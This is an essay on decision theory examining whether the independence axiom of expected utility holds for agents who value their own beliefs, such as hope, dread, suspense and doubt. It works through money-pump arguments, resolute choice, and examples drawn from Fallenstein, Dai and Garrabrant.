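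Dreier's approach works better for beliefs than it does for Maurice, because we can often actually offer the choice. Suppose we cover a coin and ask a person whether she would like to look. If she pays to look when nothing depends on it, she has shown, independently of how she ranks mixtures, that knowing matters to her. If someone blames dread for her odd choices among lotteries but would give up nothing to learn the truth earlier or later, we have less reason to believe her. Writing beliefs into the outcomes therefore lets us predict which signals a person will choose, so it is more than an excuse invented after the fact.

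### Prizes that can't be mixed

Even if the belief belongs in the outcome, some ways of including it are better than others. Alaoui argues that redefining outcomes can't explain why people avoid facts they might never learn. He adapts Savage's example of a host who has served his guests an omelette that may have been good or bad. The host can find out which it was or remain in doubt forever, and nothing he does later depends on the answer. Let p be the probability that the omelette was good.

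One attempt includes in each outcome whether the host is in doubt, which gives four outcomes, such as "good, but he doubts it". If p is 1, he has nothing to doubt, so a good omelette must have the same utility whether or not the outcome is marked as doubted. If p is 0, the same holds for a bad omelette. Remaining in doubt and finding out therefore have the same expected utility for every p, so the host can never prefer one to the other.

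Another attempt uses a single outcome, "in doubt", for every case in which he doesn't find out. The value of this outcome should approach the value of knowing that the omelette was good as p approaches 1, and the value of knowing that it was bad as p approaches 0. A single fixed value can't do both, so there must be a jump at one end or the other.

Both attempts fail because they record whether the host is in doubt but not how much. Neither problem arises if an outcome is a pair (s, p), where s is the true state and p is the probability he gives to a good omelette. For example, suppose every pair is worth √p, whatever the state. Remaining in doubt is then worth √p and finding out is worth p. These values are equal when p is 0 or 1, there is no jump, and he prefers doubt for every p in between. Alaoui's argument therefore rules out only descriptions that omit the degree of doubt. His own solution,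 which makes the unresolved lottery a prize, also records that degree.

A new difficulty is that many lotteries over these pairs are impossible. "Healthy, and certain of it" can't be a prize in a lottery that leaves a woman unsure of her health. Nobody can promise her "healthy, but only 50% sure of it" as a sure thing either, because if she understood the promise, she would be sure she was healthy. If she is a Bayesian, she also can't face an equal chance of "healthy, and 90% sure of it" and "ill, but 90% sure of being healthy". She expects to be healthy in 90% of the cases in which she is 90% sure of it, but in this lottery she would be healthy in only half of them.

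This undermines the usual proof of expected utility, which compares having each outcome for certain with lotteries between the best and worst outcomes. We can't make that comparison for an outcome that nobody could have for certain. So the redescribed agent doesn't violate independence, but we can't yet say that she satisfies it, because we can't offer her most of the choices the axiom is about.

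Savage's theory has a similar problem even without beliefs in the outcomes. Its agents rank acts, and an act is any assignment of consequences to the possible states of the world. *A Note on States and Acts in Theories of Decision under Uncertainty* (Schipper, 2016) gives the example of someone who can own a firm or not, where each option pays either $100 or nothing. Each option may or may not pay, so there are four states and sixteen acts. But in the state where neither option pays, she cannot get $100, so any act that assigns $100 to that state is incoherent. Only four of the acts are coherent. The incoherent ones include every act with the same consequence in all states, and economists rely on those acts to measure attitudes to risk. Schipper mentions that the game theorist Robert Aumann objected to such acts in a 1971 letter to Savage, giving the example of getting sunshine if it rains.

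Schipper considers three remedies. The modeller can leave out the troublesome states, restrict the agent to coherent acts, or let her rank impossible acts, just as people sometimes sign contradictory contracts. He finds all three unsatisfactory, because each limits what we can learn about the agent's beliefs from her choices. Restricting the agent to coherent options is much less of a problem here, because the probabilities are given and we don't have to infer them.

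### What the axiom still forbids

A lottery over pairs (s, p) is coherent if, whenever the agent ends up with belief p, the state really is s with probability p(s). If ν(p) is the chance of ending up with belief p, the probability of the pair is ν(p)p(s). Now mix two coherent lotteries, half and half. The pair (s, p) then has probability

½ν₁(p)p(s) + ½ν₂(p)p(s) = [½ν₁(p) + ½ν₂(p)]p(s),

so the mixture is coherent too. We never need an impossible prize to mix two possible lotteries. A coherent lottery is fully described by the chances of the belief states it may produce, so we can treat the belief states themselves as the prizes and apply independence to those.

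Applied this way, the axiom and the other three together imply the usual formula, in which a signal is worth the average of some function V over the beliefs it may produce. The person who hates uncertainty fits this formula, with minus entropy as her V. The formula doesn't separate the value of "heads, while unsure" from that of "tails, while unsure", but we don't need to separate them to predict her choices.

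Two-stage independence alone forbids some choices. Suppose a woman with even odds of being healthy can take one of two tests or let a coin toss decide between them. She will see how the coin lands, and it reveals nothing about her health, so both tests start from the same prior. Call the test she likes at least as much A and the other B. Two-stage independence implies that replacing B with A in the toss makes it no worse. But she then gets A however the coin lands, so the new toss is simply A. This means the original toss can't be better than A, so she can't strictly prefer it to both tests.

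For example, the woman who values her hope at √p values the perfect test at 0.5 and the imperfect one at 0.659. An observed coin toss between them is worth 0.580 to her, more than the perfect test and less than the imperfect one. But another patient might prefer to have a coin choose her test, perhaps because she would blame herself for choosing badly. She violates two-stage independence if only her beliefs about her health count as part of the outcome. Like the parent with the car, she cares about how the choice was made. To defend her preference, we would have to include responsibility in the outcomes as well.

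Other values also depend on more than the current belief. In *Suspense and Surprise* (2015), the economists Jeffrey Ely, Alexander Frankel and Emir Kamenica model people who enjoy the way their beliefs change, for example when watching a match or reading a mystery. They feel suspense when their beliefs may be about to change a lot, and surprise when their beliefs have just changed a lot.

The woman who enjoys surprise satisfies independence if we compare only signals from the same prior. When she violated two-stage independence, the change in her bad news had also changed her overall chance of health. Signals from one prior m all have the same average belief, so mixing two of them gives the average of their variances, and her preferences over them are linear. We can therefore count "belief x, having started from m" as the outcome and give it the value x + k(x − m)², where k is the weight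 she puts on variance.

Suspense is harder to accommodate. Suppose a woman has even odds of being healthy. She values hope at 2.414√p, where p is her probability of being healthy, and values suspense at the standard deviation of the belief she is about to hold. Without a test, she feels no suspense and her hope is worth 1.71. With a perfect test, her hope is worth 1.21 on average and her suspense 0.5, which also totals 1.71. Now the clinic offers to toss a coin privately to decide whether to run the test, then send her an envelope containing either the result or a blank sheet. Her hope is then worth 1.46 on average and her suspense 0.35, for a total of 1.81, so she prefers the envelope to both having the test and not having it.

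If beliefs are the only prizes, her preference for the envelope violates independence, since the envelope is a half-and-half mixture of the two options. If she instead learns how the coin landed before the clinic runs the test, the toss is worth 1.71, the same as either option, so there is no violation. She likes the envelope because she learns the results of the coin toss and the test together, so she feels some suspense even when the sheet turns out to be blank.

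We could redescribe her outcomes once more to record how much suspense came before each belief. Independence would then apply only to signals with the same amount of suspense. Mixing two signals with the same prior and standard deviation gives a third with that prior and standard deviation, so the axiom would still constrain how she ranks those. But it would no longer constrain how she ranks the envelope against the test or no test, because the standard deviation is 0.35 for the envelope, 0.5 for the test and 0 for no test. Each detail we add to the outcomes can leave fewer lotteries that we can mix without changing their prizes. If we wrote the whole lottery into each outcome, we could mix a lottery only with itself, and the axiom wouldn't rule out any preferences.

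## Does the argument from mutually exclusive outcomes cover beliefs?

However we define the outcomes, independence needs a justification. The most direct one is that a lottery gives you only one of its prizes. If you get A, you don't get C, so it is hard to see how C could make A better or worse.

Ordinary goods are different, because how much you want butter depends on how much bread you have. Economists at first suspected that the axiom failed to account for such connections. According to Moscati's *How Economists Came to Accept Expected Utility Theory* (2016), the economist Paul Samuelson started out as a severe critic of the theory. In 1950 he argued about it by letter with Savage, Milton Friedman and Jacob Marschak. Friedman and Savage had inferred the shape of people's utility for money from the fact that they buy both insurance and lottery tickets. According to *Samuelson & Expected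 Utility* (2017), Samuelson replied that Dostoyevsky has as much to teach about gambling as Pascal. One sentence in a letter finally persuaded him to accept the theory, and Moscati adds that the exchange also led Savage to revise his own reasons for supporting it.

Samuelson (1952), in *Probability, Utility, and the Independence Axiom*, defended the axiom on the ground that a coin that comes up heads can't also come up tails. Unlike bread and butter, which can be eaten together, the prizes for heads and tails are never received together.

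HET Website's *The Early Debates* illustrates the difference with two travel agencies. One gives you a ticket to Paris and the other a ticket to London, and you prefer Paris. Each agency then introduces a 20% chance that you get vouchers for London theatres instead of the ticket. This gives you no reason to switch, though you might well switch to London if the vouchers came with the ticket.

### The premises

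The argument runs as follows:

1. An agent who faces a lottery ends up with exactly one of its prizes.
2. What a prize is worth to her depends only on what she has once she gets it, and not on what else she might have got.
3. So if she prefers A to B, she prefers A in the cases where she would get one of them, whatever C is.
4. An option that is better in some cases and equally good in all the others is better overall.

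It follows that a chance of A, with C otherwise, is better than the same chance of B, with C otherwise.

Regret is the familiar objection to this argument. In another example from HET Website, the 20% prize from either agency is a film about Paris, which you might not enjoy if you had just missed a trip there. Suppose Paris is worth 10, London 9, and the film 5 to someone who has only missed London. The agency offering London is then worth 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 5 = 8.2. You would switch to it only if missing Paris reduced the film's value from 5 to below 1, a loss of more than four times the difference in value between the trips. A defender can also count the spoiled film as a different outcome, as with the Allais choices.

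The last premise is close to Savage's sure-thing principle. *Foundations of Statistics* (Savage 1972, first published 1954) says that hardly any other principle of decision finds such ready acceptance. But Savage illustrates it with a businessman who decides whether to buy a property by asking what he would do if he *knew* who was going to win the election. Savage does not make this reasoning an axiom, because it would bring in terms about knowledge that his theory doesn't define. His formal postulate mentions only acts and their results. The difference between the two versions doesn't matter for the businessman, who wants to know the winner only to decide about the property. But for someone who cares about knowing, "what I would prefer if I knew" describes a different situation from the one she is in.

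### Two possibilities in one belief

The person who dislikes not knowing how a coin has landed accepts that it shows either heads or tails. While the cup is over it, though, she gives each a probability of 0.5, and she holds both probabilities at once, as she might have bread and butter on the same plate. If the coin in fact shows heads, she is uncomfortable because it might be tails. Heads is worth 0 to her when she is certain of it and −0.693 when she thinks heads and tails equally likely, so its worth depends on what else she might have got.

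The same connection explains why the woman who dreads a mild or a severe disease reversed her preference when both her options were mixed with certainty of the severe form. That third lottery was supposed to matter only if it was drawn, but because she doesn't know whether it was, it adds to her dread in every case.

Someone who wants accurate beliefs rejects the same premise, because if the coin lands heads, any probability she gave to tails lowers her accuracy score. But uncertainty alone doesn't undermine the argument, since the husband who cares only about being his child's biological father can accept every premise even if he never learns whether he is.

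The defender can reasonably reply that belief states exclude each other too. The imperfect gene test will leave a woman either fairly hopeful or fairly worried, but not both. If we treat belief states as the prizes, the argument still works, and it supports two-stage independence. This reply gives up the one-stage version for people who value their beliefs, but it explains why the two-stage version still seems compelling for many of them.

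The reply can run into the same problem. Suppose the test result takes a week to arrive, and the woman spends the week dreading the result itself. The possible results are then all part of this week's belief, as the diseases were before. If she dreads a worrying result and a terrible one in the same way as she dreaded the mild and severe diseases, two-stage independence fails just as one-stage independence did. The defender can then apply independence to the beliefs she might hold during the week, but must eventually apply it to whole courses of belief from now on, because she will live through only one of those. The argument holds for whole courses of belief, but, as with ever finer outcomes, few lotteries are left to compare.

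### Fallenstein's comparison with evidence

*On The Independence Axiom* considers Benja Fallenstein's *Why You Must Maximize Expected Utility* (2012) the most rigorous defence of expected utility theory on LessWrong. Fallenstein supports independence by comparing it with the rule that a Bayesian can't expect evidence to shift her belief on average. If one result of an experiment would raise her probability for a hypothesis and the other would leave it unchanged, her present probability is too low.

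Fallenstein applies the same requirement to preferences. If one result would make an action more attractive to you than it is now, and the other would make it no less attractive, you should already find it more attractive. Suppose you can bet on heads to win $10,000 or on tails to win $100, and there is a 3% chance that the organiser cancels the game and sends you a book whatever you chose. Heads is the better bet if the game goes ahead, and your choice makes no difference if it doesn't, so you should bet on heads.

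The rule gives the wrong answer if we apply it directly to the person with the covered coin. Lifting the cup would show her heads or tails, and either would raise her from −0.693 to 0, so by the comparison with evidence she should already be at 0. But she isn't making a mistake, because lifting the cup would end her doubt as well as tell her how the coin landed. Many experiments make a person happier whatever the result for this reason, although no experiment can be expected to favour the same hypothesis whatever the result.

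Fallenstein's set-up avoids this problem by assuming that an outcome contains all the information about the world that matters to your values and nothing else. A "genie", an AI that reasons as a perfect Bayesian, chooses among complete plans on your behalf by ranking probability distributions over such outcomes. Your own doubt is then one of the facts in the outcome. Suppose the genie looks under the cup and tells nobody. It finds either "heads, and she is unsure" or "tails, and she is unsure". Each is worth −0.693, the same as the average before it looked. Fallenstein similarly holds that you may care that the parent gave each child a 50% chance of the car, because that is a fact about the world. A 50% chance that belonged to the child and to nobody's beliefs would not be such a fact.

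The argument therefore uses two sets of probabilities. The genie's probabilities weight the outcomes, and yours are part of those outcomes. Someone who chooses for herself has to use her own probabilities for both purposes. She can't look under the cup without changing the outcome, and, as we saw, many lotteries over pairs of a state and a belief are impossible for her. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz makes the related point that the usual case for expected utility assumes an agent ranks arbitrary lotteries over whatever she ultimately values, which is problematic if she may care about anything at all. When a person cares about her own beliefs, Fallenstein's argument seems to support independence only among the belief states she could actually reach.

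*On The Independence Axiom* objects instead that the genie surveys all possible histories from outside time, while real agents have to live through one. That is true of the genie, but it doesn't help the person with the coin much. Time matters to her because she spends some of it in doubt, and a description of the outcome can include how long that lasts.

### When every possibility is real

Wei Dai's *Indexical Uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence* (2009) starts from the thought that what you prefer in one possible world shouldn't depend on what happens in others, since only one of them is actual. This doesn't carry over to *indexical uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about where or when you are in the world, because the possibilities you are unsure about all exist together.

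In Dai's example, someone copies you while you sleep, and you and your copy wake in identical rooms, each with three buttons. Button A gives you vaccine A, and button B gives you vaccine B. Button C gives you A if you are the original and B if you are the copy. You want at least one of you to get an effective vaccine. Suppose A works with probability 60% and B with probability 50%, independently. Suppose also that each vaccine works either for both of you or for neither.

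| The original gets | The copy gets | Chance that at least one of you is protected |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | 60% |
| B | B | 50% |
| A | B | 80% |
| B | A | 80% |

You and your copy reason alike, so you both press the same button, and C is the best one. To you, C looks like a lottery between A and B, yet it is better than either. Dai derives the conflict with independence directly. You would rather the original got B if the copy is getting A (80% against 60%), and A if the copy is getting B (80% against 50%). Under independence, what happens in the copy's room should not affect which one you prefer for the original.

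One commenter restated the game with two strangers in rooms 1 and 2 who don't know their own room numbers. Each can press "1", "2" or "my room number", and both win $100 if they end up with different numbers. The commenter asked why this was supposed to be interesting. Dai replied that the solution never uses the probability of being in a particular room, which leaves it unclear what such a probability means. Another commenter insisted that a different location is just a different state of the world. But a single world contains both copies, so the cases aren't mutually exclusive, and the usual reason for treating them separately doesn't apply.

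Another example in the comments shows that some of these conflicts are only apparent. Button X pays $100 with probability p each time. Button Y pays $150 with the same probability, but only until it has paid once. You press a button, someone erases your memory, and you press again without knowing whether it is the first time or the second. If you have no way to randomise, you press the same button both times. X is then worth 200p in total, and Y is worth 150(2p − p²), since it pays unless both presses fail. Y is better when p is below 2/3, and X is better when p is above it. For example, at p = 0.5, Y is worth $112.50 and X is worth $100, while at p = 0.9, Y is worth $148.50 and X is worth $180.

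This would violate the axiom if Y had a chance p of paying $150 on each press, because that should always be better than the same chance of $100. But the commenter points out that Y's chance of paying on a given press is p(1 − p/2), since you may be on your second press with the $150 already gone. At p = 0.9 this is 49.5%, which makes Y worth $74.25 a press against $90 for X, so the axiom holds when the right probabilities are used.

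No such correction is possible in the vaccine game. One copy's vaccine doesn't change whether the other's works. The two are connected only through your preferences, so "I get vaccine A" has no fixed value. We can still apply expected utility if we treat what happens to the pair as the prize, as in the table. The remaining uncertainty is about which vaccines work, and only one of those possibilities is actual. The same repair works for the person with the coin if we treat the whole belief state as the prize. In both cases, the argument from exclusive outcomes holds only for the whole, not for its parts. Dai accepts that we can describe the game this way, but notes that the probability of being in a given place then plays no role in the decision.

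### Caring about worlds that didn't happen

In the comments on Dai's post, Vladimir Nesov argues that independence is only an approximation even for ordinary uncertainty, because agents in different possible worlds can in effect trade with each other. The discussion centers on a puzzle called *counterfactual mugging*. A reliable predictor tosses a coin. On tails, it asks you for $100. On heads, it gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × 10,000 − ½ × 100 = $4,950. After tails, paying only loses you $100. Some commenters would keep the money, since the game is over. An *updateless* agent pays, because it keeps to the policy that was best before it saw the coin.

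In a 2022 comment quoted in *On The Independence Axiom*, the researcher Scott Garrabrant claimed that every argument for utility he knew of assumes that you stop caring about possible worlds once an observation has ruled them out. He thinks that if a rational agent may go on caring about them, the concept of expected utility maximisation is a mistake.

Paying in the counterfactual mugging doesn't violate independence. The agent prefers the gamble that includes losing $100, but that gamble also pays $10,000 on heads, where the other pays nothing, so the two are not mixtures with the same third prize. The agent who pays is maximising expected utility over whole policies, using the probabilities it had at the start. Savage's theory already has this form. In the opening chapters of his book, a person makes one decision, once and for all, that covers every contingency. His formal postulate restricts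 how she ranks such decisions, without reference to what she will care about after an observation. Many of the informal arguments for the axiom, including the businessman's, do depend on what she will care about then, as Garrabrant says. An updateless agent can therefore satisfy the axiom but may lack the usual reasons for accepting it.

Garrabrant's own example does violate independence. A married couple, Alice and Bob, are deciding where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob's preference is stronger, so they would choose Boston if these were the only options. But there is an 80% chance that Bob will get a job he would love in California, and if he does, they will move there. Because Bob already does so well in most of the possible worlds, they agree to choose Atlanta if he doesn't get the job.

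Garrabrant calls such preferences *geometrically rational*. In a simple version, we work out each person's expected utility and take the geometric mean, which for two people is the square root of the product. Suppose Alice values Atlanta, Boston and California at 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and Bob values them at 0.2, 0.5 and 1.

| Plan | Alice | Bob | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 1 | 0.2 | 0.447 |
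| Boston | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.500 |
| Fair toss between Atlanta and Boston | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.512 |
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.710 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.671 |

The couple prefer Boston to Atlanta, but their preference reverses when each city comes with the same 80% chance of California. Like the parent with the car, they also prefer a coin toss between the cities to either one for certain. When they learn that Bob didn't get the job, they still want to move to Atlanta, because they take into account the good chance he had of getting it. They reject the premise that a prize's worth doesn't depend on what might have happened, even after they know what did happen.

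We could answer by treating Atlanta with a missed job offer as a different outcome from Atlanta with no offer in prospect. That accounts for the move to Atlanta, but to account for the toss, we would also have to include how the couple chose in the outcome.

Alternatively, we can treat whole plans as the prizes. The couple will adopt only one plan, so the argument from exclusive outcomes applies to plans. Suppose a draw picks either the Atlanta plan or the Boston plan, and Alice and Bob consider fairness only after the draw. The draw is then worth the average of 0.447 and 0.500, which is 0.474, and independence holds. But the same draw is worth 0.512 when it is part of a plan and 0.474 when it comes before the plan, so reduction fails. A thoroughly updateless couple would refuse to treat any draw as finished, so they could not satisfy the axiom this way.

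The person with the covered coin doesn't need to go that far. Once she sees heads, the chance of tails no longer bothers her, so she can agree that possibilities stop mattering when she has ruled them out. She rejects one-stage independence only because of possibilities she hasn't yet ruled out.

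## Can an agent that values beliefs be exploited?

The arguments for independence so far have compared lotteries at a single moment. Defenders of the axiom also argue that, over a sequence of choices, people who violate it will sometimes make a plan and then abandon it, or pay for something they could have kept for free. If this is true, even someone who thinks that what might have happened matters has a reason to obey the axiom.

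### Hammond's two conditions

*Consequentialist foundations for expected utility* (Hammond, 1988) derives independence from conditions on how an agent behaves in a decision tree, where some branch points are choices and others are chance events. The argument is usually put in terms of two conditions. *Dynamic consistency* means carrying out at each later point the plan you judged best at the start. *Consequentialism*, which here is unrelated to the moral theory of the same name, means choosing at each point based only on what can still happen.

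Suppose you prefer A to B. With probability p you get to choose between them, and otherwise you get C. If you get to choose, C can no longer happen, so consequentialism implies that you take A. Dynamic consistency implies that the plan you judged best at the start already included taking A. That plan gives you A with probability p and C otherwise, while the plan you rejected gives you B with probability p and C otherwise. So you prefer the mixture with A, as independence requires.

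The last step relies on reduction, because it treats a plan that unfolds in stages as a single draw with the same final probabilities. Hammond builds this into his definition of consequentialism. Grilo (2026) posted an AI-written summary of the paper, and Hammond called the summary very good. According to the summary, if two decision trees make the same consequences achievable, acceptable behaviour must lead to the same consequences in both, even if the trees have different shapes. Anything that ought to affect the decision, including regret and the decision process itself, must therefore count as part of the consequences. Hope and dread would have to count as well.

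But Hammond also assumes that the agent can face every finite tree whose branches end in the given consequences. This assumption is harmless when the consequences are sums of money, but when they include beliefs, many of the trees are as impossible as the lotteries over pairs of a state and a belief. We can still make the argument with whole belief states as the consequences, but then it supports two-stage independence, not one-stage independence.

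Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, reaches independence again, together with completeness and transitivity, from the requirement in the title.

### Acting against your own preferences

Gustafsson assumes that it is irrational to follow a plan if you prefer another available plan, and that rational preferences never force you to do something irrational. He doesn't assume that a rational agent always carries out her plans.

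Suppose someone prefers A to B, but prefers the mixture of B with C to the mixture of A with C. In the tree above, she can plan to take A or plan to take B. At the start, she prefers the plan to take B, so following the plan to take A would be irrational. But if the draw then lets her choose, she prefers A, so taking B would be irrational. Either way, she acts against one of her preferences.

These two assumptions rule out only outright reversals, which isn't enough for expected utility theory. An agent could still prefer A to B but be indifferent between the two mixtures. To rule this out, Gustafsson also assumes that preferences are complete and transitive, that a preference survives some small worsening of the better option, and that making one possible outcome worse makes the whole lottery worse. We can then make A slightly worse while the agent still prefers it to B. Because she was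 indifferent between the original mixtures, she prefers the mixture with B to the one with the worsened A, which is an outright reversal.

Gustafsson describes the extra assumptions as notably stronger. Some agents that value beliefs reject the last of them. For example, the woman who enjoys surprise may like a test more when its bad news is worse.

### A tree with payments

In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Gustafsson shows how these conflicts can lead an agent to lose money. A *money pump* is a series of offers that leads someone to pay for what she could have kept for free, even though she knew in advance which offers were coming. The last condition matters because anyone can lose money to someone who knows more than they do.

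His tree for the Allais choices adapts one that the statistician Howard Raiffa published in 1968. Someone who makes the common choices prefers a sure $1 million (Gamble 1) to a 10% chance of $5 million with an 89% chance of $1 million (Gamble 2), but prefers a 10% chance of $5 million (Gamble 4) to an 11% chance of $1 million (Gamble 3). Suppose she would pay more than $200 to exchange Gamble 2 for Gamble 1, and more than $200 to exchange Gamble 3 for Gamble 4. She owns a ticket that gives her Gamble 3 if a fair coin lands heads and Gamble 2 if it lands tails. Before the toss, a dealer tells her that she can pay him $100 now to go away, and that if she doesn't, he will return after the toss and offer to exchange her gamble for the one she prefers, for $200.

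| Coin | What she holds | What the dealer offers for $200 | Her preference after the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Gamble 3 | Gamble 4 | Exchange |
| Tails | Gamble 2 | Gamble 1 | Exchange |

Before the toss, her original ticket gives her a 5% chance of $5 million, a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of nothing. If she makes the exchange whichever way the coin lands, her chances as assessed before the toss are exactly the same, but she is $200 poorer.

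She knows that she will accept the later offer, so before the toss she is choosing between losing $100 and losing $200. She pays the $100. She ends up with her original ticket and $100 less, though she could have kept the ticket without paying anything by refusing every offer. Since she pays at the first opportunity, we don't need to assume anything about how she would behave after making a mistake.

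The loss depends on how she plans. A *naive* chooser picks the plan that looks best now without asking whether she will keep to it. A *sophisticated* chooser predicts her later choices, starting from the last, and picks the best plan she will carry out. A *resolute* chooser picks the best plan and sticks to it. Suppose that at the start of this tree, her favorite plan is to refuse every offer.

| Chooser | What she does | What she pays |
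|---|---|---|
| Naive | Sends the dealer away unpaid, then accepts the exchange | $200 |
| Sophisticated | Foresees the exchange and pays the dealer to leave | $100 |
| Resolute | Refuses every offer | Nothing |

*On The Independence Axiom* at first described sophisticated choosers as immune to money pumps, because they never depart from their plans. Elliott Thornley pointed out in a comment that this is false on the usual definition, since they can still pay for what they could have kept for free. The author agreed and added a note that only resolute choosers are safe.

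### Machina's reply

Machina accepts dynamic consistency and rejects consequentialism. On his view, a risk you have already run still matters, much as what you ate for lunch affects what you want for dinner. After the coin lands tails, the owner of the ticket should still take into account that it could have landed heads. She then ranks Gambles 1 and 2 as parts of the original ticket, as she did before the toss, so she has no reason to pay for an exchange.

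His example is a parent who tosses a coin to decide which of two children, Ann or Ben, gets a car. Suppose Ann wins. If the parent considered only what can still happen, she would want to toss again, since she prefers a toss to simply giving Ann the car. But she gives Ann the car because Ben has already had his chance. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson replies by including fairness in the description of the outcomes. The parent can then consider only what can still happen and stop after one toss.

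This works well for the parent, because fairness is a good reason to care about a toss that is over. Such a reason is harder to find for the ticket's owner. She can say that missing a prize hurts more when she had a good chance of it, but that also describes the outcomes more finely and doesn't show that she should take past risks into account for their own sake.

### Sticking to the plan

The philosopher Edward McClennen defended resolute choice in a 1990 book. A resolute agent looks at the whole decision tree before anything happens, chooses the best plan and carries it out, even at points where she would choose differently if she had no plan. *On The Independence Axiom* compares this with keeping any commitment that was worth making but has since become a burden.

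Gustafsson argues that if such an agent still prefers to make the exchange when the time comes to refuse it, refusing goes against a preference that already takes into account everything she cares about. Although the plan was a good way to get what she wanted at the start, it no longer is.

Perhaps adopting the plan changed her preferences, so that she no longer wants the exchange. Then she avoids exploitation by the dealer only by giving up the preferences she was supposed to be defending. As Gustafsson puts it, "the defeat of money pumps is a victory for money-pump arguments". Or perhaps the plan makes her unable to accept the exchange. But then binding herself to the plan is an extra option that the decision tree should include, and we can attach a penalty to it that makes it unattractive.

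The agent might also care about keeping to her plans, or about not being money-pumped. Gustafsson thinks it is irrational to care about either for its own sake. Once she has lost the chance to keep something for free, that loss is a sunk cost, and she should ignore it.

Thornley summarised these objections as the dilemma that a resolute agent either acts against her preferences or changes them. *On The Independence Axiom* answered that an agent can have preferences about the whole course of events, and that these preferences stay the same throughout. This seems coherent. But such an agent never prefers the exchange after the toss, so she is following Machina's approach and must give the same explanation of why a possibility that can no longer happen should affect her choice.

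In *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz agrees that nobody can exploit a resolute chooser, but argues that rationality doesn't require resoluteness, because rationality governs each action individually, not the whole sequence. He also questions whether being exploitable always proves that someone is irrational.

### Paying to keep a belief

The first kind of agent that values beliefs has stable tastes, assigns a value V to each belief state and maximises the expected value of V. One example is the woman who values hope at √p, who would pay to keep a test result sealed. An observer who cares only about her health would see her pay without changing her chance of being healthy.

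For comparison, suppose a restaurant customer pays a cent to exchange an onion pizza for a pineapple one, another cent to exchange that for a mushroom one, and a third to get the onion pizza back. If he cares about which pizza he eats, he has paid three cents for what he already had. But if he doesn't care about pizza and just enjoys making the waiter run to the kitchen and back, he has bought three trips for a cent each and got what he paid for. We can check this by keeping the other pizzas on the next table, so that the waiter no longer has to run. If the customer then stops paying for exchanges, he was paying for the trips rather than the pizza.

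The hopeful woman likewise gets what she pays for, which is more time spent hoping. A dealer can't sell her ignorance, then knowledge, then ignorance again, because she never wants the knowledge. More generally, suppose that an event k has probability P(k), and that her plan gives her an expected value of Wₖ after that event. The whole plan is worth

Σ P(k)Wₖ.

If the agent changes what she will do after one event, only that event's term in her plan's value changes. Her best plan at the start therefore includes the best choice after every event, and she will still consider that choice best when the event occurs. She can consider only the future and still carry out all her plans without effort. The dealer cannot exploit her violation of reduction as long as she counts the time spent hoping as part of what she gets.

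Someone could still extort money from her by threatening to tell her the result. But anyone with something to lose can be threatened, and paying an arsonist to spare your house doesn't show that your preferences are irrational. A money pump is different because the victim can refuse every offer and keep what she had.

The person who dislikes not knowing how a coin has landed is more surprising, because she violates one-stage independence and so might seem open to Gustafsson's argument. She prefers sure heads to a fifty-fifty chance of heads or tails, but her preference reverses when each option is mixed with sure tails and she doesn't see the result.

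We can try to turn this into a sequence of choices. Someone uses a fair draw to decide whether to place the coin tails up or give her a choice. If she gets the choice, she can have the coin placed heads up or tossed under the cup. Offering her the choice reveals the result of the draw. If she plans to ask for heads, she will know that the coin shows heads when she gets the choice and tails when she doesn't. She is never in doubt, so this plan is worth 0 to her at the start. Planning to ask for a toss would leave her in doubt half the time and is worth −0.347, so she prefers heads both before and after the draw.

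The reversal disappears because it depended on her not knowing the result of the draw. A dealer who wants her to change her mind halfway through the tree has to tell her where she is in it, and this information changes what the options are worth to her. So this kind of argument can't show that she is irrational to violate one-stage independence. It could still work against preferences that violate two-stage independence, but hers don't.

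### Anxiety that passes

The second kind of agent has feelings that depend on what she expects to do. Caplin and Leahy's theory of anticipatory feelings allows for this. Suppose that in a month a woman will choose between a safe asset and a risky one. The safe asset is worth 9 to her and the risky one 10. But if she expects to choose the risky one, she will spend the month worrying, which will lower her utility by 2.

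| What she chooses | If she expected to choose the safe asset | If she expected to choose the risky asset |
|---|---|---|
| Safe asset | 9 | 7 |
| Risky asset | 10 | 8 |

Today, she prefers the safe asset after a calm month, which is worth 9, to the risky asset after an anxious month, which is worth 8. But once the month is over, her choice can't change how anxious she was. The risky asset is now better by 1 whether she was calm or anxious, so she takes it.

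If she is sophisticated, she foresees that she will take the risky asset, worries for a month and ends up with 8. She would pay up to 1 today for a contract that binds her to the safe asset. If she is resolute and knows it, she can have the calm month and the safe asset without paying for a contract. If she is naive, she plans to choose the safe asset, stays calm because she believes she will, and then takes the risky asset. She ends up with 10, more than she would get if she were sophisticated or resolute, but only because she was wrong about what she would do.

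A dealer can exploit her if she is sophisticated. Suppose she owns the safe asset, and he announces that in a month he will let her exchange it for the risky one for free. She knows that she will accept, so she starts to worry, and the value of her prospects falls from 9 to 8. She would now pay him up to 1 to withdraw an offer that she could refuse later.

But she hasn't violated independence. Her ranking of the four outcomes in the table never changes, and we can extend it to lotteries over them by taking expected values. The trouble is that her feelings today depend on a choice she hasn't made yet. Ordinary decision trees can't represent this, because each branch must end in an outcome with a fixed value, and here the value of choosing the safe asset depends on what she expected to choose. We could instead leave her past worry out of the outcomes, since it no longer affects her choice,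 and say that her preferences change during the month. The money pumps in *Money-Pump Arguments* still wouldn't apply to her, because they hold the agent's preferences fixed.

Her case supports Rabinowicz's doubt that exploitation proves irrationality, because it shows that someone can satisfy the independence axiom and still pay for what she could have kept for free. Paying for the contract seems sensible, since she can't trust herself to choose the safe asset. Whether she should be able to trust herself is a separate question. Gustafsson's objection to resolute choice is particularly strong here, because by the time she has to keep to her plan, she has already had the calm month it was meant to secure and gains nothing more by keeping to it.

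### When the chances of beliefs don't add up

The third kind of agent cares about which belief states she may reach, but doesn't value a signal at the average of V over those states. She violates two-stage independence, and the sequential arguments apply to her in full.

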